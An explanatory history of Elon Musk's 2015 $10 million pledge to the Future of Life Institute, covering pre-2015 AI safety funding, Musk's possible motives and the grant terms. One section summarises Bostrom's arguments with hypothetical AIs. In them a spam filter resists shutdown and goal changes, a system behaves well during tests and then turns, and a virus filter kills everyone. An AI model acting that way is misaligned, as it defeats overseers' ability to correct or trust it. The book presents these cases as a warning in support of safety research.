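# Elon Musk's 2015 Ten-Million-Dollar Gift to the Future of Life Institute

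## The Future of Life Institute and AI safety funding before August 2014

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a ten-month-old volunteer group in the Boston area. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015), written for the institute a week after the news came out, gives the purpose as "a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity". According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, the resulting grant competition was the first peer-reviewed program of its kind. People still discuss the gift partly for that reason, and partly because Musk went on to help found OpenAI, later sued it, and started an AI company of his own.

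### What AI safety research is

AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The announcement of the gift, which the robotics site Robohub carried as *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), described the goal as AI systems "doing what we want them to do".

That is harder than it sounds, because an instruction can leave out most of what the person giving it had in mind. Suppose an engineer who wants a clean floor builds a cleaning robot and scores it by how little dirt its camera records. A robot that parks itself facing a blank wall gets a perfect score, and so does one that drags a rug over the mess. Both do exactly what the score rewards, but the score is a poor measure of how clean the floor is.

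With a cleaning robot this is a nuisance, since someone notices, switches the machine off and rewrites the rule. A system that trades on financial markets or balances a power grid could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. The hardest case is a system that plans better than the people in charge of it, because they may no longer be able to correct it. The extreme version is a superintelligence, a machine intellect that greatly exceeds humans in almost all fields. Nothing like it existed in 2014, when even the best AI systems each did one narrow job, such as labeling photographs or transcribing speech. That year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, in which he argued that such a machine could be very difficult to control.

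An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Permanent ruin can leave survivors, as in a collapse from which civilization never recovers. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are the usual examples of existential risks, and people who worry about superintelligence add AI.

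Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later helped fund the institute's first round of grants, uses the phrase "risks from AI" to mean any risks that could emerge as AI systems become more capable, including deliberate misuse and catastrophic accidents. Its staff thought it plausible that these systems would match humans at a wide range of cognitive tasks sometime this century. Much AI safety research does not depend on this happening. A proof that flight-control software will never issue a certain command is useful whether or not anyone ever builds a superintelligence, so a computer scientist who finds superintelligence far-fetched can work on such proofs in good conscience.

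### The institute in 2014

Five people founded the institute in March 2014. Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became its president. Anthony Aguirre was a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and founding engineer of Skype, was the wealthy member of the group and already supported several organizations working on existential risk. Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark's wife, was later a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Viktoriya Krakovna later became a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind. None of the five was then an established AI researcher.

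Tallinn linked the new institute to an older group in England, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University, which he had helped to found. CSER's staff welcomed the institute in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). The notice included the institute's mission statement, which began, "To catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". The statement does not mention AI and refers only to "new technologies and challenges".

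The opening event had the same breadth. It took place at MIT on May 24, 2014, under the title "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", with the actor Alan Alda as moderator. *FLI launch event @ MIT* (Tegmark, 2014) lists the five panelists and their topics. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, was to cover synthetic biology, his Harvard colleague Ting Wu personal genetics, and Andrew McAfee of MIT automation and the economy. Only two panelists had AI as their subject. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, was to cover near-term AI and autonomous weapons, and Tallinn was to cover long-term AI scenarios. The event gave little reason to expect that the institute would be running a worldwide AI grants competition within a year.

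The Future of Life Institute had hardly any money in 2014. According to its tax return for that year, available on ProPublica's page *Future Of Life Institute*, it took in $201,329, all from contributions, spent $22,410, and ended the year with $178,919 in net assets. It paid no salaries, even to the founders, who were its officers and directors. This fits the description of the institute as a "volunteer-run research and outreach organization" quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

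Musk's pledge was about 50 times what the institute had raised in its first calendar year ($10,000,000 ÷ $201,329 ≈ 49.7) and roughly 446 times the $22,410 it had spent between March and December. The comparison with spending is a better guide to the work the gift would create. The money raised in 2014 would have kept the institute going for years at its existing pace, but the five unpaid people running it had no experience of giving away millions. They would need reviewers, contracts with universities and someone to check the reports.

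### Who paid for the research

Very few people worked on AI safety at the time. According to *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, a 2017 guest post on the AI Impacts site, two institutes did almost all of the work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, had a budget of about $950,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with money from the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins. It first aimed to bring about advanced AI sooner, but Yudkowsky came to think that such systems could be dangerous, and the institute turned to studying how to make them safe. The investor Peter Thiel helped pay for its public conferences from 2006. By 2014 its researchers were pursuing their own mathematical program, which put little emphasis on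 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which was already coming to dominate the rest of AI.

The rest of the $1.75 million, about $800,000, went to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research center at Oxford University directed by Bostrom. Its staff worked mostly on what they called macrostrategy, the question of which large choices matter most for humanity's long-run future, and did little technical work. So the field consisted of one group of philosophers and one group of mathematically minded outsiders, neither close to the laboratories building AI systems. Industry researchers began to get involved in 2015, according to AI Impacts.

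The $1.75 million estimate covers organizations that described their own work as AI safety or that people in the field identified as doing such work. Where an organization worked on AI safety only part of the time, the author estimated the share. The author also drew on comments and data from people in the field, including Krakovna. The estimate leaves out mainstream computer science research on verification (proving that a program meets its specification), control and transparency. Some of that research might well bear on the problem, but it was excluded because nobody could easily say how much was relevant or what it cost. A looser definition would give a bigger number. As a measure of spending expressly on keeping very capable AI under control, $1.75 million is probably about right, and an error of a few hundred thousand dollars either way would matter little.

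The US National Science Foundation, which pays for a large part of American academic computer science, spent $184.87 million on its Division of Information and Intelligent Systems in fiscal year 2014, according to figures that AI Impacts collected. That is about 106 times what MIRI and FHI spent together. The comparison is loose, because the division also supports work on databases and on how people use computers, and because the foundation is only one funder in one country. Public money for making AI systems work better was still plentiful by comparison, and a computer science professor could seek it from the foundation. In 2014, an academic who wanted to work on keeping future systems under control had in practice to know one of a handful of private donors or fit the research under some other heading.

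Musk's $10 million was nearly six times what the whole field spent in a year. However, AI Impacts counted money in the year researchers spent it, whereas a recipient may take several years to spend a pledge. Spread over three years, the gift would still have come to nearly twice the field's 2014 budget each year.

### Musk as a donor

In 2014 Musk was 43, ran Tesla and SpaceX, and chaired SolarCity, a maker of home solar power systems. That September *Forbes* put his fortune at more than $10 billion, largely because Tesla's stock had risen. Most of his wealth was in shares of his own companies.

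Musk had a small charity, the Musk Foundation, which he and his brother Kimbal set up around the end of 2001. He put in a little over $2 million in its early days, mostly in eBay shares. A *New York Times* investigation of its tax filings, which the Deccan Herald republished in 2024, found that the foundation had $40,121 in the bank in 2014. The pledge to the institute was about 250 times that balance, so the foundation could not have paid it without a large new contribution from Musk.

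Because Musk tended to top up the foundation as it spent, its grants are a better guide to his giving than its bank balance, and they were also modest. Quartz assembled nearly two decades of the foundation's returns and found that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015. That comes to about $6.9 million over fourteen years, less than Musk's single pledge to the institute. Most recipients got small sums. In 2012 the foundation gave $8,750 to neurosurgery researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, $10,000 to the Los Angeles Police Foundation and $25,000 to a campaign against the city's traffic. Earlier it had given $5,000 to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and $19,200 to the Clinton Foundation. The *Times* also found grants for a food charity that Kimbal ran and a wooden temple that burned at the 2013 Burning Man festival. It is hard to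 find a plan in these grants. The foundation's declared interests were science education, children's health and clean energy, but not AI.

In April 2012 Musk signed the Giving Pledge, in which Warren Buffett and Bill Gates ask billionaires to commit most of their fortunes to charity. He told Fortune (2012) that his friend Jeff Skoll, an eBay co-founder, had talked him into it, and that signing was "not a change in what I am doing". He said he ran his companies partly "to have a positive effect on the world", and he spoke of donating his assets upon his death. On this view, Tesla and SpaceX were already doing the good that other rich people did through foundations, and he could give away his fortune later.

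Musk could also give quickly when something interested him. In May 2014 the cartoonist behind the website The Oatmeal reviewed a Tesla car and, in the same post, asked Musk to help pay for a museum at Nikola Tesla's last laboratory, on Long Island. Musk replied on Twitter within hours that he "would be happy to help". By July he had promised $1 million and a charging station for electric cars (Fortune, 2014). The $1 million was a tenth of what he would offer the institute six months later, and about twice what his foundation gave away in an average year.

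The $10 million gift to the institute was therefore very large compared with Musk's earlier giving, though it was less than a tenth of one percent of his fortune. It also went to a cause that his foundation had never listed. However, Musk already had ties to people working on that cause as an adviser to Tallinn's center in Cambridge, and CSER (2015) introduced him as one when it reported the gift.

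## Why Musk decided to give, August 2014 to January 2015

Musk was already worried about AI before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, though accounts of his gift commonly start with the book. He had voiced the worry on television in June 2014, and his biographer Walter Isaacson traces it back to 2012. The book probably did shape how he thought about AI. He recommended it on Twitter on August 2, 2014, and a little over five months later he pledged $10 million for research on the problem it described.

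### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom opens the book with a fable about sparrows. Tired of building nests, they decide that an owl would make a useful servant and go looking for an owl egg to raise. One sparrow objects that they should learn to tame owls first. The rest answer that finding an egg is hard enough and that taming can wait. Bostrom spends most of the book defending the objecting sparrow's position.

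Musk illustrated the argument with a spam remover in an interview that Business Insider quoted in *ELON MUSK*. Suppose engineers build a program whose only goal is to keep the amount of spam in the world's inboxes as low as possible, and they keep making it more capable.

Bostrom starts from what he calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at finding the actions that will bring about a given result, and that skill does not settle which result to aim for. He thinks people tend to assume that a very clever machine would also grow wise or kind because they generalize from human beings, who share a long evolutionary history. In an earlier paper, which Pasick quotes in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, he granted that someone might build a superintelligence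 that values human welfare. But he thought it "probably technically easier" to build one that values "nothing but calculating the decimals of pi", since a programmer can write that goal down exactly. Under this thesis, the spam filter gets better at reducing spam as it gets smarter, but it does not acquire the concerns that made people dislike spam.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently rational being would recognize moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can accept that such truths exist, but he would answer that a machine could know everything about human morality and still have no motive to follow it, just as a historian can understand a religion without believing in it. They disagree about whether understanding a moral reason is enough to make an agent act.

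Bostrom also observes that very different goals favor the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence. A filter stops no spam once someone switches it off, so plans that keep it running score higher. Plans in which nobody rewrites its goal also score higher, because a version with a different goal would let spam through. More computers would let it read more mail, and better technology would let it do more about the spam it found. A machine built to calculate pi would have the same reasons to stay switched on and gather computers, and neither machine would need a survival instinct or ill will toward people. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, makes a similar case about self-preservation and resources in *Our Final Invention*, another book that Musk recommended.

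None of this would be very alarming if engineers could watch the filter improve and correct it as they went. Bostrom therefore spends a good deal of the book on speed. He expresses the pace of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people do the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the work on itself, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. In the simplest case, the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, so the system's intelligence grows exponentially. A system that doubled its ability every month would go from a tenth of its engineers' combined ability to ten times their combined ability in under seven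 months.

Bostrom considers rises that take decades, rises that take months or years, and rises that take days or less. He thinks the slowest kind is unlikely. In a fast rise, the leading project could get so far ahead that nobody could stop it, and its builders might get only one chance to set the goal correctly. If the filter started deleting real mail during a slow rise, its engineers would notice and fix it, but in a fast rise they might find out too late to fix it. Testing is of limited help, because a system that can predict its engineers' reactions could find that behaving well during tests is the best way to eliminate spam in the long run. Bostrom calls the point at which the good behavior ends the "treacherous turn".

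Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, illustrated where this could end with a program that removes viruses from email. If the program killed everyone and shut down every computer, nobody would send email again, so no viruses would arrive. Armstrong called this "sort of a silly example", but he chose a harmless purpose to show that a machine can be dangerous even if nobody gives it a wicked goal.

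Bostrom concludes that people must solve the problem of control before they build a superintelligence. They could limit what it can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or installing tripwires that shut it down. He regards these measures as temporary, because people build powerful systems to use their power. The lasting solution is to give the system the right goals, which is hard because nobody knows how to write human values down as a program. This work could take decades, and in 2014 hardly anyone was doing it. Bostrom's argument therefore gives a donor a reason to fund research long before anyone is close to building a superintelligence.

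Skeptics have disputed every step of the argument. In a thread on the online forum LessWrong that November, called *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, one commenter insisted that an AI system need not be an autonomous agent and that he could program one never to leave its box. Another replied that many people would surely try to build autonomous agents, and asked how anyone could be sure of such a program after twenty versions, each designed by the one before. Much of the dispute is about how quickly AI will improve. Someone who expects decades of gradual improvement also expects time to correct mistakes, and can accept the points about goals without sharing Bostrom's alarm.

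### What Musk said in 2014

Musk's first widely reported warning of 2014 came in a CNBC interview on June 17 (Weiss, *Elon Musk*, 2014). He had just invested in Vicarious, a California company that he said was "essentially emulating the human brain" (Pacific Standard, *Should We Be Worried About Artificial Intelligence, Um, Turning on Us?*, 2014). He had also held shares in DeepMind, a London AI company, until Google bought it in January. He told CNBC that he was not looking for a return on either investment and that he liked "to just keep an eye on what's going on".

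His interviewers were plainly surprised. Musk mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network tries to exterminate humanity, and added that its makers had not expected that. "Nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition," he said, quoting Monty Python. When Kelly Evans asked which dangers he could do something about, he answered, "I don't know." He also did not think that a colony on Mars, the aim of SpaceX, would offer an escape, since the AI would follow people there.

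Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July. Musk may have seen a copy early or read Bostrom's papers, but what he said in June does not sound like Bostrom. He sensed that something could go badly wrong and gave an example from the movies, but he did not explain how it would happen.

Musk then tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." The New York Times (2018) reproduced the tweet with a time stamp of 10:33 p.m. on August 2, while Pasick's copy is dated August 3, presumably because of time zones. In a second tweet, Musk hoped that humans are not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but called this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

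In late October he spoke at a symposium at MIT, where he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared developing it to "summoning the demon". He thought governments should begin to regulate it. He said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* (2014) reported the speech along with Musk's remarks from June and August. It also quoted Roger McNamee, a technology investor, who had told CNBC that worrying about AI seemed irrelevant compared with mass surveillance, unwinnable wars and pollution. McNamee thought other disasters would arrive first, and did not argue that the danger from AI was unreal.

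In November 2014, Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers respond to one another's essays, briefly posted a comment by Musk on a piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Musk wrote that progress in general AI was "close to exponential" and that only people with "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could know how fast it was. He warned that something "seriously dangerous" could happen within five years, or ten at most. SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* (2014) reported a spokesperson's explanation that the text came from an email and that Musk had not meant it for publication. Edge took the comment down, but a screenshot had already spread.

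Readers on LessWrong, many of whom shared Bostrom's concerns, thought the forecast was much too early. One wrote that seeing demonstrations and talking to chief executives did not make Musk an expert. The forecast matters to his motives whether or not it was accurate, because someone who expected serious danger within ten years had a good reason to fund this cause during his lifetime rather than in his will.

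In the text SlashGear printed, Musk also says he had "never raised this issue until recent months", a sentence missing from the version quoted on LessWrong. If he meant in public, this fits the record well, because his warnings became frequent only after June.

Musk was worried before he praised the book, so it cannot be the only cause of either the worry or the gift. Between June and the autumn, however, he began using the word "superintelligence", and his example became a spam remover that concludes it should remove humans, which is very close to Armstrong's virus filter. Pasick had repeated Armstrong's example in his article about the August tweets, and Barrat's book was also in circulation, so Musk could have picked up the idea from several places. His reading most likely showed him how the harm he already feared could come about.

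### DeepMind, Google and Larry Page

The origin of Musk's fear is harder to establish, because the best-known account appeared nine years later. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), adapted from Isaacson's authorized biography of Musk, reports that Musk met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at a conference in 2012 and invited him to the SpaceX factory. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilization on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk sat silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work.

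Musk's memory of the scene may be embellished, and he was about to start a rival AI company when he described it to Isaacson. But he gave the same reason for the investment on CNBC in 2014, when he had no such company. The $5 million stake was half the size of his later pledge to the institute. He was willing to spend millions to watch AI two years before Bostrom's book appeared.

A shareholding of that size gave him little control. Near the end of 2013 Musk learned that Google planned to buy DeepMind. He and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the sale. According to Isaacson, they left a party in Los Angeles to plead with Hassabis over Skype from an upstairs closet. Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, should not control the future of AI. Google announced the purchase in January 2014. Page agreed to create a safety council with Musk as a member, but it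 met only once, at SpaceX, and Musk concluded that it was worthless. Isaacson gives no date for that meeting, so it may have happened after the gift.

The story Musk tells most often also involves Page. During an argument about whether it would matter if machines replaced people, Page called Musk a "speciesist", someone biased in favor of his own species. Isaacson places this argument at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation, describes a three-day party in Napa for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. International Business Times' *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'* (2023), which summarizes the Times investigation, puts the insult at that party.

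Musk himself gave the later year under oath. He had sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that its leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and in April 2026 he was the first witness at the trial. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his testimony that his concerns about AI crystallized at a meeting with Page in 2015. His concerns began earlier than that, since he had called AI the biggest existential threat in October 2014, but 2015 may be the right date for the insult.

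If Page made the remark in the summer of 2015, about half a year after Musk pledged the $10 million, it had no part in the decision. The later date has better support, from Musk's testimony and from reporters who could describe the party in detail. Isaacson also says that Musk brought up AI almost obsessively during late-night talks at Page's house, so his account may merge several arguments.

Better evidence of how Musk saw Page before the gift comes from his earlier biographer, Ashlee Vance. In *A Peek Inside the Mind of Elon Musk*, a passage from his 2015 book, Vance recalls a long dinner at which Musk confided that Page might be building a fleet of AI-enhanced robots capable of destroying mankind. Vance does not date the dinner, but it was the first of a long series of monthly meetings for the book, which came out that spring, so it almost certainly took place before the pledge. Musk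 considered Page a close friend with good intentions, but saw those intentions as part of the trouble because Page assumed that machines would always obey. Musk said Page "could produce something evil by accident."

### How the institute reached Musk

Tegmark tells the institute's story in the epilogue of *Life 3.0* (2017), his book about AI and the future. According to the study guide publisher SuperSummary, he describes visiting the Science Museum in London and being deeply moved by the thought of humans being replaced by their own inventions. He decided to focus on the institute and on AI safety. He writes that the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 aimed "to shift the AI-safety conversation" away from arguments about how worried to be and toward research that people could begin at once.

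The first contact between Tegmark and Musk is poorly documented, but they could have met through existing connections. The most obvious link is Tallinn, who had ties to the Cambridge center that Musk advised and, like Musk, was an early investor in DeepMind. That he connected them is an inference from these overlapping interests. Musk's October speech at Tegmark's university also gave them an opportunity to talk, but it does not show that they did.

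The institute gave Musk something to fund in response to his worry about AI. In June 2014 he could not name anything he could do about the danger. By the end of the year, Tegmark and his colleagues were assembling researchers who could say which problems needed work, and they wanted to pay for that work. Siegel reported on Robohub that when Musk announced the gift, he pointed to the "leading AI researchers" who were calling AI safety important and said he agreed with them.

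### The competing accounts of his motive

Of Musk's possible motives, fear of an accident has the most evidence from the time. He expressed it on CNBC, on Twitter, at MIT, to Vance over dinner and in the email that Edge published by mistake. The email is stronger evidence than the public remarks because he was not writing for an audience of millions and sounded, if anything, more frightened. His investments over two years also fit this explanation. The evidence establishes that he had this fear, but it cannot show how much the fear influenced his decision.

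Distrust of Google is harder to weigh as a motive, because most of the evidence is recent and comes from Musk while he was competing with the companies he was describing. At the trial he said he had worried about AI for years and had wanted "some sort of counterpoint" to Google (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*, 2026). The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned 'charity' mission* (2026) gives his fuller account of the quarrel, in which Page said that human extinction would be fine as long as AI survived. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the Page anecdote "oft-told". Musk gave much the same reason for backing OpenAI in an interview with *The Economist* that July, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026).

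All of this testimony concerns OpenAI, the laboratory that Musk helped to start at the end of 2015, and he had obvious reasons to present himself as the guardian of its mission. He owned a rival, xAI, and was asking for more than $150 billion in damages. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, was no more neutral. He told the jury about "a tale of two Elons", according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman* (2026), and argued that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit arm and turned against OpenAI only after it succeeded without him. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it was "ironic" for a man so worried about extinction to be building a company in the same field. The advisory jury did not have to decide what Musk had been thinking in January 2015. It sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's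 *Live updates* (2026).

The emails shown at the trial are stronger evidence than the testimony because they predate the lawsuit. On June 24, 2015, Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to Musk a laboratory that would build general AI for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A PC Gamer writer who read the documents concluded that Musk seemed sincere at the time about a nonprofit for the good of humanity. Altman was seeking Musk's backing and chose his words to win it, evidently believing that safety and the spread of power would appeal to him. However, the email is only indirect evidence of why Musk made the gift, because Altman sent it five months afterward.

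Before the gift, Musk's distrust of Google was mostly doubt about its competence. In the Edge email he credited the leading AI companies with "great steps to ensure safety" but questioned whether those steps would work. Vance heard the same doubt about Page, whom Musk expected to do harm by mistake. Until 2015, then, Musk's distrust of Google was largely a fear of an accident. Grants to university researchers would also have been an odd way to counter Google, since its engineers could read the published results like anyone else. A competing laboratory fits that purpose much better, which is a reason not to use Musk's account of OpenAI to explain the earlier gift.

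Musk may also have wanted influence over the field, although a peer-reviewed competition gives a donor little say because other people choose the projects. His stakes in Vicarious and DeepMind let him follow their work, and his attempt to block DeepMind's sale to Google shows that he wanted more than that. After failing to steer a company from inside, he might have turned to funding research outside. But if he wanted control, he could have hired researchers himself.

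The remaining possible motive is reputation. By the end of 2014 Musk's warnings had made him a target for jokes, including a segment by the comedian Stephen Colbert, and critics kept pointing out that he was not an AI researcher. Appearing alongside researchers who had endorsed work on safety was a good answer to both. A wish for better press could help explain why he announced the gift so publicly, but it does not explain his 2012 investment in DeepMind or the private email. The size of the gift is weaker evidence of his motives than it seems, because it was so small relative to his fortune. In November, a LessWrong commenter trying to devise a bet that would test whether Musk believed his own forecast wrote that a dollar was worth so little to him that it was hard to test his sincerity with money.

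## The announcement and terms of the gift, January 2015

Musk announced his pledge on January 15, 2015, ten days after the institute's first conference ended and three days after the institute published an open letter he had signed. A week later, it invited researchers to apply for the money. The public documents describe the terms in fair detail but contain much less information about what Musk later paid.

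### The Puerto Rico conference

The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from January 2 to 5, 2015, in Puerto Rico. Some later accounts place it in 2014, but *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), published within a month of the event, gives these dates. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016), 79 people took part, including AI researchers from universities and companies and experts in economics, law and ethics. Tallinn paid for the whole conference. The institute reported that it spent 5 percent of $2.9 million, or about $145,000, on conferences that year, most of it on this one.

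Musk attended the conference, according to CSER, whose staff helped organize it. He was already on the institute's scientific advisory board, as was the physicist Stephen Hawking. The institute later counted the gift among the three main results of the conference, along with the open letter and a list of research priorities that became the basis of its grant program.

### The open letter

The institute drafted the letter, circulated it among the people at the conference and published it on January 12. The signatories argued in four paragraphs that AI research was succeeding, that its benefits could be enormous, and that researchers should therefore also study how to make AI systems robust and beneficial. They thought this work could start at once, and they did not ask anyone to stop or slow AI research.

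The list of research priorities was a separate twelve-page document by Tegmark, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. It divided the technical work into four problems: verification, validity, security and control. Validity means that a system that meets its specification does not also do something unwanted. The cleaning robot that parks itself facing a blank wall would pass verification, because it does exactly what its score rewards, but it would fail validity. Security means keeping outsiders from tampering with a system. Control means being able to correct a system after it starts running, or in the document's words, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" The document also covered law, ethics and the job market, and ended with a concern raised by Eric Horvitz, a research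 director at Microsoft, that people might one day lose control of superintelligent systems.

More than 150 people signed at first, and the count passed 8,600 by the end of the year. The early signatories included Russell, Hawking, Musk, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and the entrepreneurs behind DeepMind and Vicarious, the two AI companies in which Musk had invested. Many signatories did not share Musk's fears. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, signed although he thought one-sided reporting on AI's supposed dangers was harming the field's reputation. Tegmark wanted common ground between people like Etzioni and people who saw superintelligence as an existential risk, and both groups could agree to a call for research. A signature therefore showed support for the research but was little evidence of how dangerous the signatory thought AI was.

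### Musk's statement

Musk relied on those signatures when he explained the gift. In the announcement that Robohub carried, he said that he agreed with the leading researchers who had signed, "so I'm today committing $10M to support research aimed at keeping AI beneficial". Three months earlier he had compared AI development to summoning a demon, but this explanation did not mention extinction or Google, and Etzioni could have accepted it. Space Daily's *Elon Musk Donates 10 Mln to Keep Artificial Intelligence Human Friendly* (2015) reproduces his more flippant tweet about the gift, which ended, "It's all fun and games until someone loses an I."

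The public reason Musk gave in the statement is probably sincere, but it cannot be the whole reason, because he was already worried before the letter. The researchers' support may have mattered more to the timing, since it meant that respectable people were available to do the work.

Musk said he was "committing" the money, which does not mean he had already handed it over. The institute's staff were less careful about this distinction. Galef wrote in his January 22 post that Musk had "decided to donate" and called the gift a pledge, but in the February 1 newsletter he wrote that Musk "has donated $10 million". Newspapers and technology sites also mostly reported a donation.

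### Musk's conditions and the institute's rules

Applications opened on January 22. The institute set out the rules in a request for proposals, a public call for applications that reviewers judge competitively. The text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015). The copy on the institute's website is dated December 2015, but it refers to a program "announced this month", so the wording must be from January.

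That call omits one important restriction, which appears only in GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an explanation of why Open Philanthropy added its own money. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that created Open Philanthropy with the foundation Good Ventures. Neither Musk nor the institute seems to have published a gift agreement, so the last column of the table is partly inferred.

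| Term | Detail | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial | Musk |
| Administration | The institute runs the program | Musk, by choosing the institute |
| Fields | Most of the money for technical AI research, the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy | Probably the institute |
| Applicants | Researchers anywhere in the world | Unclear |
| First round | $6 million | Unclear |
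| Yearly payments | $2 million a year for three years | Probably Musk |
| Overhead | At most 15 percent | The institute |

The even yearly payments are the clearest example of a condition attached to the gift. GiveWell describes them as a restriction on Musk's funding, and the institute had no obvious reason to impose them on itself, since they made its job harder. Musk's motive is unknown. Yearly payments would have let him see some results before he had given the full amount, or they may just have suited his finances, as most of his wealth was in shares.

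The division between fields looks much looser. On the day of the announcement, CSER reported that a majority of the money would go to technical research. A week later, the Future of Life Institute expected to spend "very roughly" 50 percent on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics, and 15 percent on education, and said the shares would depend on the applications. Musk probably did not insist on a technical majority, since the institute planned for only about half.

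The origin of the $6 million limit is less clear. GiveWell states that the figure applied "from the outset", but its evidence is the institute's own call, which promised grants "totaling about $6M". Open Philanthropy's staff considered whether the limit would rise if the proposals were very good, and decided that this was unlikely. So the limit was firm in practice, whoever chose it. It left $4 million of the pledge for later competitions, which the institute said would probably concentrate on the areas that had gone best.

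Overhead is the share of a grant that a university keeps for buildings, administration and other general costs. American universities often charge the federal government 50 cents or more for every dollar of direct project spending. Under the 15 percent limit, a $250,000 grant pays for about $217,000 of research ($250,000 ÷ 1.15). At 50 percent, the same research would require about $326,000. The limit left more of Musk's money for research, but some applicants were unsure whether and when they had to negotiate the lower rate with their universities.

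The institute required applicants to work on making AI "more robust and/or beneficial" and excluded proposals to make AI more capable. It gave priority to research that would still be useful if AI became far more capable. It accepted projects on near-term problems if the solutions were likely to be first steps toward solving long-term ones, so computer scientists who did not expect a superintelligence could also apply. The money was for work that the National Science Foundation, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA or a company would probably not pay for.

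A small team could request a grant of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 for a project of up to three years, and a research center on AI policy could request $500,000 to $1.5 million. Applicants sent a short proposal by March 1, and those who passed a first screening sent a full one by May 17. Outside experts then reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them. Musk had no part in choosing the winners under the published procedure. The institute planned to name them around July 1 and start the projects on September 1.

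Demand was far greater than the institute had planned for. In *AI grant results* (2015), posted on March 30, the Future of Life Institute reported about 300 applications requesting a total of about $100 million, or nearly $17 for every dollar available. It invited about a quarter of the applicants to continue. In an email that GiveWell reproduces, the institute told these finalists to expect a much higher success rate for requests of $250,000 than of $500,000, and a higher one again at $100,000, and urged them to cut costs wherever they could.

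This advice spread the money over more people, but several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing because long proposals for small sums were hardly worth the effort. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds. GiveWell suspected that the pressure on budgets was one reason, and that it might help explain why few of the winning projects dealt with deep learning, then the most active part of AI research. GiveWell never asked the people who withdrew, so this is only a plausible guess.

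### How the yearly payments left money unspent

The institute could award up to $6 million but spend no more than $2 million in any one year. Researchers could apply for one, two or three years of funding, and most wanted about the same amount each year. Funding projects of one or two years would therefore make it harder to award the full $6 million within the annual limit.

Suppose the panel picks three-year projects that cost $1.5 million a year altogether and one-year projects that cost $0.5 million. All of them start in September 2015.

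| Year | Three-year projects | One-year projects | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | $0 |
| Second | $1.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Third | $1.5 million | $0 | $0.5 million |
| Total | $4.5 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |

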